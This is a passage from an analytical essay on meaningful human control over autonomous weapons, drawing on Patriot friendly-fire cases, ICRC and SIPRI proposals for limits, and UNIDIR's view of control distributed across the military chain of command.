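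Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before it fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, one of them fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F-18 instead.

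The officer had meant to decide for himself whether to fire, but he either did not know what his order would do or forgot under pressure. Sharkey's conditions cover the target and its surroundings but don't explicitly require the operator to understand the weapon. Article 36 and UNIDIR do, and the F-18 case shows why that is necessary.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and wrote a warning about its automatic mode in 1992. He argues that the Army trusted the system naively after the 1991 Gulf War and then cut its crews' training and experience. A general who asked him for help described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

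American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems, but Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### Other air defence systems

To see whether the problem extended beyond the Patriot, Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into monitors, leaving them with a small but "impossibly complex" role. Most of the time operators have little to do, so their attention drifts. When something goes wrong, they must quickly judge whether the machine is right, though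 they may not understand how it reached its result.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The crew had received warnings of incoming cruise missiles. It tried to ask its superiors for permission to fire but could not get through, and it had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse the two. A person apparently decided to fire, but without the time or awareness that Sharkey requires.

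Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Bode and Watts, the ship's instruments had displayed the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew disregarded them. Teaching operators to distrust the machine would not have helped. They have to know when to trust it, which Hawley says crews can learn only through long experience with difficult cases.

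Bode and Watts derive three conditions for meaningful control from these failures. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions and what its weaknesses are, they must understand the situation, and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of simply trusting it. They should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts want states to write these conditions into international law as limits on developers.

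The study's four cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often supervision fails. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and nobody investigates an operator who declines to fire at an airliner. The cases do show how operators fail, and the failures are similar across countries, systems and decades.

Bode and Watts also argue, more broadly, that years of using these systems have led armed forces to see a reduced human role as normal, which undermines efforts in Geneva to agree on a higher standard. This is plausible, but harder to demonstrate than the failures.

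### What approval is worth

In each of these disasters, at least one condition that Sharkey or Bode and Watts require was missing. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and had learned to trust the system, the Iranian crew had seconds and no contact with its headquarters, and the officer in the F-18 case did not understand what his order would do. These cases fit the view that approval works only under certain conditions, but they do not prove it, because the evidence includes no comparable operators who had time, knowledge and training and caught the machine's errors. Cummings's experiment suggests that approval is risky even outside combat.

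Hawley doubts that operators can meet the conditions when they supervise a highly automated system. He says it is unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably, because people are very poor at staying alert when nothing is happening. The Army improved matters after 2003 by accepting that the system could be wrong and teaching crews to question its classifications. But training did not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

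Even so, Hawley does not conclude that people must choose every target. A crew that decides each shot may be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. After the F-18 loss, the US Air Force required its own authorisation for every Patriot launch. Hawley writes that this effectively took the system out of the fight, since missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

Others would limit when the weapon may fire. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that a system unable to tell missiles from aeroplanes needed much tighter rules of engagement. The coalition controlled the skies over Iraq, so almost any aircraft there was bound to be friendly. A rule against firing at aircraft might have saved both crews even if the operators had been no more vigilant. Because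 the system could not tell which objects were aircraft, the rule would have had to cover anything that might be one.

This is also a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for missile defence. The exception depends on the weapon firing only at objects, but the Patriot crews believed they were firing at objects. A better rule would depend on how likely the system is to mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile in that airspace. Amoroso and Tamburrini could add this under "where" or "how". They consider such systems hardly problematic, partly because of a 2014 statement by Sharkey's own committee that the systems had "constant vigilant human evaluation". Hawley's experience suggests that nobody should count on such vigilance.

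Approval might still be worthwhile because it makes somebody responsible. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli 2026), a law article in favour of meaningful human control in the US military, cites the view that keeping a person in the loop helps with accountability. After the F-18 loss, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do. Bode and Watts warn that operators can be held responsible for failures in how others designed and ran the system. An operator who cannot realistically catch an error or make a considered moral choice can still be blamed. Accountability, the last of Amoroso and Tamburrini's jobs that such an operator can still do, may therefore be the least valuable.

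Air defence is an unusually hard test because the attacker sets the pace. Twenty years after the Patriot losses, misidentification remains a danger. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, an American warship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile. Both pilots survived. When software recommends buildings or people to attack, however, the side using it decides how long the reviewer gets, unless the target is about to move or strike. That side can allow more time by hiring more reviewers or proposing fewer targets.

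This makes hurried approval harder to excuse. Commanders could often remedy the lack of human evaluation that Guyot and Moyes criticized in 2026. Guyot and Moyes want a halt until there are international rules. But Sharkey, like Amoroso and Tamburrini, would let a person choose from a computer's list if they properly examine the targets on it.

Bode's *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. If an operator has already picked a target vehicle and the munition only homes in on it, a person still chose the target, and Sharkey's conditions apply to that choice. If the munition picks the target itself, it is at Sharkey's Level 5, and he would reject it however carefully the operator had chosen the area.

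## ICRC and SIPRI limits on the weapon, its targets and its surroundings

The ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, give much more weight than Sharkey to choices made before the weapon starts searching. Both think that limits set in design and at activation can secure control if they are tight enough. These limits cover what the weapon can strike, where and for how long it can search, and who else may be there. Both organisations usually want someone to supervise the weapon as well, but they do not require a person to choose each target.

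### Lessons from weapons in service

The ICRC held its first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in March 2014 and a second in March 2016, with representatives of 20 states. Its report on the second meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), starts from the idea that armed forces already restrict the autonomous weapons they have, so experience with those weapons may help states decide where to set limits.

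One speaker described the C-RAM, which defends military bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A commander decides when to switch it on, oversees it and can switch it off. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and uses them to work out the zones in which it will fire. Bullets that miss destroy themselves. The speaker said nobody had reported harm to civilians in 11 years. That is a good record, but the C-RAM fires only at incoming projectiles, which are never civilian.

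The Mark 60 CAPTOR, a mine tethered to the seabed, works under different limits. It stores the signatures of enemy submarines and launches a torpedo when it detects a match. Nobody can communicate with it once it is laid, so control depends on the quality of the signatures and the choice of location. States would also tell other states where they had placed such mines.

In a background paper for the meeting, the ICRC listed five elements that may make control meaningful: predictability of the weapon; its reliability; human intervention during its development, deployment and use; knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings; and accountability afterwards. These closely resemble Article 36's elements, and the ICRC cited that group's work. The ICRC also listed operational limits that affect control: the weapon's task, type of target, force, surroundings, mobility, running time and level of supervision.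 A government could write most of these limits into an order or a treaty more easily than a demand that commanders be well informed.

The ICRC left open whether the control people clearly exercise when they design and activate a weapon could make up for having little or no control while the weapon selects and strikes targets. In 2016 the ICRC doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with IHL outside "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

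### Who controls what, when and how

The ICRC and SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 to work out what human control requires in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report, draws on that workshop, but its views are not the official position of either body.

They begin with difficulties that Article 36 had already raised: sensor readings cannot settle questions of value, the facts may change after activation, and users don't know what will trigger the weapon. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether engineers could ever solve these problems. Some thought a sufficiently sophisticated weapon would need less control from its user, while others argued that the law requires human judgement however good the machine becomes. Both groups expected users to take the same kinds of practical measures, at least for now.

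Before describing those measures, Boulanin and colleagues settle four points that the phrase "human control" leaves vague:

- **Who exercises control:** the users, meaning everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack. Several people may share the task.
- **What they control:** the use of the weapon in a specific attack and the consequences of that attack. This is wider than control over the critical functions, because the consequences also depend on what the weapon meets.
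- **When they control it:** above all during use, which runs from activation until the attack ends.
- **How they control it:** through a combination of measures that depends on the weapon, the surroundings and the users.

Boulanin and colleagues decide when control is needed by working backwards from the attack. If a commander will need to limit the search area, for instance, engineers must build a weapon that lets her do so. This approach was partly a response to the GGE, which in 2018 had divided a weapon's life into phases, from early research to assessment after use. Delegates there tended to treat control in each phase as equally important. Like Roff and Moyes, Boulanin and colleagues do not accept good design as a substitute for the commander's judgement. The ICRC had told the GGE in 2019 that control in design alone would not be enough.

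The ICRC and SIPRI reduce all this to a two-part requirement. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, so they need to understand both the weapon and the place. They must also exercise judgement and intent in the use of force, which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions in that attack. Someone could meet one part and fail the other. An officer might know exactly what a weapon will do but be unable to change its settings or call it off, or might be able to stop it at any moment but have no idea what it is about to strike.

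### Three kinds of measure

The measures fall into three groups. **Controls on the weapon's parameters** limit the types of target it can strike, where and for how long it can operate, and the effects of its warhead. They also include fail-safe mechanisms that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area. Users may also be able to mark schools and hospitals as places the weapon must not strike.

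These controls help most when the target's legal status is unlikely to change. A warship remains a military objective throughout a two-hour search. A bridge may be a military objective only while enemy troops are about to cross it, so matching the target profile does not make a strike on it lawful. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on parameters alone can ensure compliance with the law in most combat, because circumstances change too much.

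**Controls on the environment** keep people and objects that should not be attacked away from the weapon. At sea and in the air, a military may declare an exclusion zone and enforce it against civilian ships and aircraft. On land, it may put up fences and warning signs or broadcast warnings. Users can also choose to use the weapon in a place where there are no civilians.

Armies marked and fenced minefields to keep civilians out, but Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to reduce the risk, and most states went on to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. A fence works only as long as somebody maintains it and people don't need to go inside, so it protects civilians much better from a weapon that runs for an hour than from one that remains active for years.

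**Controls through human–machine interaction** let people supervise the weapon and intervene. Supervisors need a reliable link, enough information to understand the situation and enough time to act. Depending on the link, the weapon can take from milliseconds to minutes to respond to a person's decision. Boulanin and colleagues share Sharkey's concern about hurried approval. They write that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon could in effect be autonomous if the operator merely rubber-stamps the machine's choice.

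Supervision can also take more people than armed forces might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula that the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

people needed = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and four such vehicles need nine. Errors go unnoticed if the team is too small, and coordination suffers if it is too large. An army that buys autonomous weapons to put one operator in charge of many would give up much of this supervision.

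### When one limit makes up for another

Boulanin and colleagues expect users to need all three kinds of measure in most circumstances, but in proportions that vary with the weapon, so that a strong measure can make up for a weak one. For example, when a ship defends itself against a large number of incoming missiles, the crew can switch the defences on and off but cannot examine each missile before the system fires. Human supervision is therefore weak, and they argue that stricter controls on the environment and the weapon must compensate.

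The crew might declare an exclusion zone and use radar and radio to keep civilian aircraft out. They could set the system to fire only at small, fast objects heading for the ship, and switch it on only while an attack is likely. By the time a missile appears, the crew has settled most of what a careful supervisor would want to check.

This works only if the other measures guard against the particular mistake that the supervisor can no longer catch. The Patriot crews in 2003 also had very little time, but an exclusion zone for civilian aircraft would not have protected the friendly aircraft they shot down. Boulanin and colleagues suggest keeping friendly forces out of the area too, but the allied aircraft had to fly there to do their job. The relevant substitute would have been the tighter rules of engagement that Coyle wanted.

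An enemy can also remove several safeguards at once. Boulanin and colleagues warn that the enemy may jam the link on which supervision depends, and advise users to plan for this with a restricted target type and a fail-safe mechanism. The enemy can also interfere with attempts to control the surroundings. The user is then left mostly with the weapon's parameters, which they say are rarely enough alone. Their reasoning suggests not launching the weapon in that situation, though they do not state this as a rule.

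### The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would set some of these limits in advance. Its position paper, reissued in December 2025, proposes two prohibitions and restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It bases this on a customary rule against indiscriminate weapons, which nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC compares a user who cannot tell what will set the weapon off to someone firing blind.

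The ban would cover weapons that are unpredictable by design and weapons that become unpredictable in a particular setting. A commander might understand how a weapon behaves in an empty desert but not know which objects would trigger it in a port, so she could not lawfully use it there. The ICRC has particular doubts about weapons that use machine learning, especially if their functioning can change after activation, and about swarms whose members interact in ways that nobody programmed.

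How much this would prohibit depends on what counts as a sufficient explanation. Engineers could train an image-recognition system, freeze it before launch and measure its error rate over thousands of tests. A commander might then predict its performance quite well without being able to explain why it classified one vehicle as a tank. The ICRC asks for the ability to understand, predict and explain, but with only "a reasonable degree of certainty" about effects. Boulanin and colleagues ask for less knowledge of the machine's inner workings. They think users need to know enough to foresee what it will do, and they regard complete predictability as impossible. But they warn that shallow knowledge becomes dangerous when a complex system fails, because the user may not understand the problem in time to correct it.

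This ban also has an ethical basis. Boulanin and colleagues, drawing on a 2018 ICRC report on ethics, argue that autonomy weakens the connection between a decision to use force and its results. The strike may come hours or weeks after activation, anywhere in a wide area, and for reasons that the user does not understand. As the connection weakens, she can more easily feel that the machine is responsible.

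### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Article 36 supports the same ban, mainly because it considers such killing dehumanising. The ICRC also makes a legal argument about control, that users activating a weapon cannot judge the status of people it has yet to find.

A civilian who steals weapons from a military base, for instance, is a lawful target if he is helping the enemy but not if he is stealing for himself, and sensors would record the same movements in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks.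 If the weapons could not recognise surrender or injury, an army that used them in large numbers might also violate the rule against fighting on the basis that nobody will survive.

One speaker at the 2016 meeting suggested that a machine might sometimes do better than a person. During the battle of Fallujah in 2004, American marines had to tell fighters from civilians in a split second. A machine could wait longer for signs of a person's status before it attacked, but waiting helps only if the machine can recognise those signs. The ICRC's examples concern signs whose meaning depends on the situation, and a better camera would not make that meaning clear.

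The ethical argument would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. A person may decide to spare an enemy soldier they could lawfully kill. A weapon that strikes whenever its readings match a target profile removes that choice, unless a supervisor has the time and means to step in. Boulanin and colleagues also report the objection, raised by Article 36 as well, that such killing is dehumanising.

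The ICRC now wants stricter limits on weapons aimed at people than its 2020 joint report with SIPRI did. In that report, Boulanin and colleagues wrote that such weapons would probably need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. They mentioned excluding human targets as a possible measure but did not propose a ban. The ICRC's proposed treaty would not allow supervision to make up for the difficulty of judging people.

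The ICRC points to precedents for protecting people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but still permit anti-vehicle mines, and they prohibited lasers designed to blind people but not lasers used against equipment. They agreed to ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle, and the ICRC thinks states should act equally early on autonomous weapons that target people.

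By the summer of 2026 the GGE's draft text contained no such prohibition. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed wording that would cover any weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, and any weapon whose target profile represents a person. It added two reasons that concern use outside the battlefield. Police forces might acquire these weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might obtain them.

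### Limits on the remaining weapons

Predictable weapons that target objects would remain legal under the ICRC's treaty, within strict limits. Users could direct them only at **military objectives by nature**, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Hotels, bridges and hills would be excluded because they become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. In August 2026 the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to its normal route. A weapon launched to find such buses could not detect that the bus had become civilian again. Earlier GGE drafts included the limit to military objectives by nature, and the ICRC asked for its return.

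The rule would make target profiles much safer, but it would also make some military targets harder to attack. An army whose enemy moved troops in ordinary lorries could not use autonomous weapons against them, even on a road it knew the enemy was using. It would have to find the lorries and attack them with weapons that a person aimed.

The treaty would also limit the **duration, area and scale** of each operation, including the number of strikes a weapon could carry out. The ICRC wants to limit strikes because of the rule of proportionality. Each additional strike makes it harder for the commander to judge all of them when she activates the weapon, and she generally cannot justify a harmful strike by the benefits of the others. The ICRC makes an exception when several strikes serve one objective, such as disabling a single air-defence system, but insists that even this larger attack must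 be a finite event. It thus shares Article 36's concern that an attack could grow to cover a whole campaign.

The ICRC would also confine these weapons to **situations in which civilians and civilian objects are absent**. This may be its most demanding restriction, because it would exclude most towns and cities. Here too the ICRC's position is stricter than the earlier joint report, in which Boulanin and colleagues would have users compensate for the presence of civilians with a smaller area, a shorter running time and constant supervision.

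Finally, users must be able to **supervise the weapon, intervene and switch it off**, to the maximum extent feasible. The ICRC links this to the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Where supervision is not feasible, the weapon must have a means of destroying or neutralising itself. The ICRC does not accept a weapon's speed as an excuse for lacking supervision. If a commander could feasibly choose a slower weapon that allowed someone to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require her to use it.

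The munition that searches a coastal district for radars would meet the limit on targets, because radars are military objectives by nature, and its two-hour running time may be acceptable. But the commander would have to know that there were no civilians in the district, and would need a link to the munition wherever one was feasible.

### Existing law or new law

The ICRC argues that many of these limits follow from existing law, and that states should already impose them through rigorous legal review of new weapons. This raises the question, which the Dutch government asked in 2017, of whether new rules are necessary. The ICRC argues that they are, because states disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons and a treaty would give developers and users one clear standard. It also wants to set limits before practice changes. Armed forces have so far mostly used these weapons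 against typical military targets and away from civilians, but the ICRC sees signs that they are loosening both constraints.

The ICRC thinks that existing law does not answer every ethical question either. The position paper largely leaves ethics aside, but one of its grounds for that ban is that targeting people is ethically unacceptable. Someone who rejected this moral argument would have to decide whether the legal one was enough. The legal argument is strong for a battlefield where soldiers may surrender at any moment, but less conclusive for weapons under constant and effective supervision, which the joint report had left as a possibility.

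SIPRI has concentrated on working out what the law already requires. The 2020 report left open whether states should adopt binding rules, voluntary standards or guidance on good practice. It first recommended that states agree on how the three kinds of control measure apply and identify gaps in existing law. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2021 SIPRI report by Boulanin, Netta Goussac and Laura Bruun, examines the limits and the type and degree of human–machine interaction that IHL requires. A 2022 SIPRI report covered accountability for violations, and a 2023 report covered what IHL permits, prohibits and requires.

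The two approaches complement each other. The ICRC cites SIPRI's 2021 report to support its view that an attack begins at activation, and cites the 2023 report when discussing the ambiguity of the white flag. SIPRI's work helps governments check whether their weapons comply with the law, whatever they think of a treaty, while the ICRC is trying to persuade states to accept limits that some of them do not believe the law contains.

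### Whether limiting effects amounts to control

One objection is that the ICRC and SIPRI mistake making a weapon safe for controlling it. If an army cleared a valley of civilians, fenced it off and released a weapon that would fire only at tanks for one hour, the weapon would probably not harm anyone the law protects. But the army could achieve much the same result with anti-tank mines that switch themselves off after an hour, and few people would say that a soldier controls a mine once he has buried it.

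Any weapon leaves its user's control at some point. An artillery crew cannot steer a shell, yet people would say that they controlled the attack, because they chose the target and knew roughly what the shell would do. A commander who sets tight limits on a weapon can likewise know the range of possible results and accept responsibility for all of them. Boulanin and colleagues therefore require judgement and intent as well as certainty about effects. If the manufacturer had fixed the hour and the target profile, and the commander switched the weapon on without knowing either, the effects would be equally limited but she would not be in control.

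The comparison with artillery is imperfect, though, because the crew chose where the shell would land. The commander in the valley knows only that she would have been willing to attack any tank the weapon strikes, given what she knew when she activated it. This is enough for an incoming missile, because nothing about the missile could give her a reason to spare it.

A tank's crew may try to surrender while the weapon is active. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that if ethics required a person to reason about every use of force, it would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those aimed at unoccupied military objects. The ICRC does not go that far and would let a weapon attack an occupied tank, with a supervisor where that is feasible and a self-destruct mechanism where it is not. If the crew raised a white flag after the enemy had jammed the communication link, the limits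 would still protect civilians outside the weapon's permitted area, but nobody could call off the strike.

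## UNIDIR's account of control spread over the chain of command

Boulanin and colleagues allowed several users to share control of an attack. Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose and strike targets, argues that control normally works this way. Politicians, planners, intelligence analysts, lawyers, commanders and pilots each decide part of an attack, and most finish their part before anyone releases a weapon. UNIDIR published a version of her account in 2020 and has since worked on what it means in practice. These publications give their authors' views, not an official UN position.

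### What UNIDIR asked in 2014

UNIDIR thought the phrase "meaningful human control" was a good way to start a discussion, but its 2014 paper did not propose a definition. In UNIDIR's view, governments and the public could use the phrase whatever their technical knowledge, and without predicting how robotics would develop. The phrase also left room for ethical concerns that the law might not cover.

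Experts at that year's CCW meeting had suggested two narrower approaches. One was to ask only how predictably a weapon complied with IHL, which testers could measure, at least in theory. UNIDIR worried that engineers would then replace human judgement with whatever data a computer can read, and asked whether anyone would accept a program that classed all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. The other was to require human intent behind every decision to launch a potentially lethal attack. UNIDIR asked whose intent would count: the designer's, the programmer's, the manufacturer's, the commander's or the operator's.

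To turn meaningful human control into an international rule, states would have to settle what people must control, and how they could keep control when a link fails or machines outpace them. UNIDIR put four further questions to them:

- What do "meaningful", "human" and "control" mean, and how does the phrase differ from its rivals?
- What would provide assurance that people are exercising this control?
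- Do people need it equally at every stage of the military process?
- Would the rule cast doubt on weapons already in use?

UNIDIR pointed out that "control" in military usage covers several stages, including collecting intelligence, analysing the context, identifying a target, checking that the attack will be discriminate, weighing proportionality and deciding to attack. Sharkey concentrates on the moment when a person chooses a target, while Ekelhof looked at who does the work at all the other stages.

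### From a political aim to a target

Ekelhof interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners, took part in courses on targeting and observed military exercises. In 2020 she and Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR drew the process of deciding to use force as an iceberg in an infographic, *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*. Outsiders see the weapon at the tip, while the decisions that led to its use lie under the water.

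Political leaders, at the bottom of the iceberg, decide whether to intervene, subject to the United Nations Charter's prohibition on the use of force. Strategic commanders translate the political aim into military objectives, and operational commanders turn those objectives into tasks. Tactical commanders direct the units, aircraft and weapons that carry out the tasks. Suppose a government wants to stop air raids on its cities. Its strategic commanders might set the objective of closing the enemy's airfields, operational commanders might select particular runways and fuel depots, and a tactical commander would send the aircraft.

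Ekelhof and Persi Paoli write that decisions at all three military levels must comply with IHL and the rules of engagement. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The political decision may therefore limit what a pilot can do years later, although the politicians never see a target.

Armed forces follow two versions of this process. In deliberate targeting, they know about a target early enough to study it and schedule an attack. In dynamic targeting, a target turns up too late for that, and they go through much the same steps in far less time. Pilots don't necessarily know more in dynamic targeting. Commanders may give a pilot only the coordinates of an area to patrol and then, once a target appears, only the information the strike requires. Ekelhof says pilots may not even know what type of target they are attacking.

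The infographic leaves out self-defence and combat in which opposing forces meet directly. Soldiers under fire have no planning staff to share the decision with, so the account fits air campaigns much better than it fits an ambushed patrol. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also took much of their terminology from Western doctrine, though they think the underlying ideas apply more widely.

### A planned strike in the rain

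Ekelhof's main example appears in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), her post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. People have already picked the target, so the JDAMs are not autonomous weapons.

Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points the bombs should hit, the weather forecast and a recommended number and type of weapons. There is also an estimate of harm to civilians, which is low as long as the mission follows certain precautions. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander at the operational level have already checked and approved the target. The mission then goes through six phases:

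1. **Find:** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, following coordinates programmed in advance.
2. **Fix:** Aircrew normally use sensors to confirm that they have the right target. In this weather the pilot typically cannot see the compound, and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and the earlier checks.
3. **Track:** The compound doesn't move, so the pilot has little to do except keep flying.
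4. **Target:** This is the point for considering the law, civilian harm and the danger to friendly forces. The operational staff did so before the flight, and the pilot only has to make sure that the aircraft has the coordinates and the settings for the bombs' impact.
5. **Engage:** A computer suggests the best time to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch.
6. **Assess:** The pilot reports on the strike, but may know little more than that the bombs hit. Others may have to find out what damage they did.

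Commanders also decide who may authorise the release. They tend to keep that authority at a high level when they are worried about civilian harm. When the risk is low, as it is here, they often let the pilot strike without asking again. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or carries out a legal analysis.

The pilot comes close to merely pressing a button when prompted, and so to failing Article 36's test. Ekelhof also gives the opposite argument, that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and may have enough information to be satisfied that the strike is lawful. She thinks both sides are wrong to focus on the pilot and should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe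 the human role.

### What the organisation has to know

If Ekelhof is right, operators need much less knowledge than many definitions require. The pilot must be able to fly the mission, release the bombs in the right conditions and recognise when something has gone wrong. Other people can know what the compound is for, who lives nearby and why the attack is proportionate. Article 36 can accept much of this, because the legal duties it relies on also bind planners. Sharkey cannot accept it, because he requires full awareness of the target area when the attack starts, and perhaps nobody has that on this night.

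Commanders do not have first-hand knowledge either. Loren Voss points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that decision-makers depend on analysts when they decide whether something is a military objective, weigh proportionality and take precautions. A rule that required one person to know everything relevant to an attack would prohibit most planned bombing.

Ekelhof warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. But her example describes how armed forces work, and a critic could reply that pilots ought to know more than they do. Whether the practice is good enough depends on how well information moves through the organisation. Suppose families fleeing a battle take shelter in the compound an hour before the strike, and an analyst watching the road sees them arrive. This helps the families only if the analyst can quickly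 reach someone with the authority to call off the pilot.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is also limited because the JDAMs fly to a point that people chose. For the munition that searches a coastal district for radars, planners may have mapped the district, lawyers may have approved the target profile and the commander may have set the two-hour limit, but even their combined knowledge does not identify which radar it will strike. Ekelhof's account can excuse an operator's ignorance when somebody else has the knowledge. When nobody has it, the commander still has to rely on the kinds of limits that the ICRC and SIPRI propose.

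### Whether anyone is left in control

One objection to this account is that if everybody controls a small part of an attack, perhaps nobody controls the whole attack. The pilot trusts the commander, the commander trusts the analysts, and the analysts may trust software whose makers assumed that somebody would check its results. The bombs could hit a clinic even if all of them did their jobs properly. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, similarly argues that no single actor understands or controls an autonomous weapon's decisions well enough to be legally culpable.

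Ekelhof makes the problem harder by writing that control is spread across individuals "and sometimes technologies". An armed force could hand one step after another to software, describe each change as a new division of labour, and still claim that its control was distributed. Her description includes no test for when too few steps remain with people.

The number of targets matters too. According to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI, one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about two a minute. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each spent ten minutes on every target, they would need 1,500 working hours a day, which is nearly 190 people on eight-hour shifts. An army with fewer people could still have all three sign off on every target, but after looking at it for only a few seconds each. Identifying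 a target is not the same as attacking it, but Ekelhof places much of the control in these early checks. RUSI calls for clear frameworks for human control and accountability in automated targeting.

One reply is that when people share a task, each person's part can still be identified. In a working chain of command, people know who approved the target, who estimated the civilian harm and who could authorise the release. IHL places duties on all who plan or decide on an attack, so one person's failure need not excuse another's. Insisting on a single controller could also put responsibility on the person nearest the trigger, who is the easiest to blame and, in Ekelhof's strike, knows the least.

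Some of those who shaped the original idea also think of control in layers. In a later essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff, Moyes's co-author in 2016, described human control as the set of structures people create to manage the conduct of war, and wrote that it was appropriate to look beyond limited engagements. But she and Moyes had also insisted that somebody at the tactical level judge the legality of each attack. In Ekelhof's example, the legal judgement is made at the operational level but concerns one compound on one night. This serves the purpose of Roff and Moyes's rule, since nobody has approved a whole campaign at once.

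That suggests a way to meet the objection without returning to a single controller. Many people can contribute to an attack, provided that at least one of them has the duty to combine their knowledge, judge the particular attack and stop it if necessary. Ekelhof does not state this requirement. She accepts that meaningful human control could still help set a threshold for acceptable behaviour, but doesn't say where it should be. The philosophers' tracing condition comes closer to supplying it. Under that condition, an outcome must lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility.

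The GGE's draft text also refers to a "chain of human command and control", and some military lawyers prefer to speak of human command. In *Box V* (2026), a March statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots noted the draft's phrase and welcomed its continued recognition that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

### UNIDIR's consultations and scenarios

UNIDIR has since tried to find out what people in the chain of command should do. Between November 2024 and March 2025 it held meetings in The Hague, Brasília, Pretoria and Singapore, where officials and scholars worked through scenarios and discussed the law. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of IHL to LAWS* (Afina, 2025) reports the measures they suggested and sorts them by whether they come before, during or after an attack.

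Before an attack, states should write legal requirements into their purchasing contracts and specify each party's responsibilities. Lawyers reviewing a weapon should record their assumptions, the limits they found, who took part and what each person decided. During an attack, which Afina takes to include planning, the commander should ask why the mission needs an autonomous weapon, and consider another weapon, another time or non-lethal force. Afterwards, investigators should assess the damage and collect forensic evidence, and the state should withdraw the weapon if necessary. Good records would make it much harder for anyone in the chain to claim that someone else made the decision.

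Afina gives an example of why engineers may need local knowledge. In some rural regions, herders carry guns to protect their livestock. Engineers who do not know this may train a weapon on data in which a person with a gun is normally a fighter. Local people and regional specialists know why the herders are armed, but they have to tell the engineers long before any commander considers using the weapon there. A commander who learned about the herders on the day of the attack could decide not to launch, but she couldn't retrain the weapon.

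Many participants thought sensors and software might help to estimate civilian harm, but that the human commander should ultimately decide whether an attack was proportionate. Afina found that participants disagreed about whether autonomous weapons were unlawful by nature, and that many of their disagreements about IHL predated the weapons.

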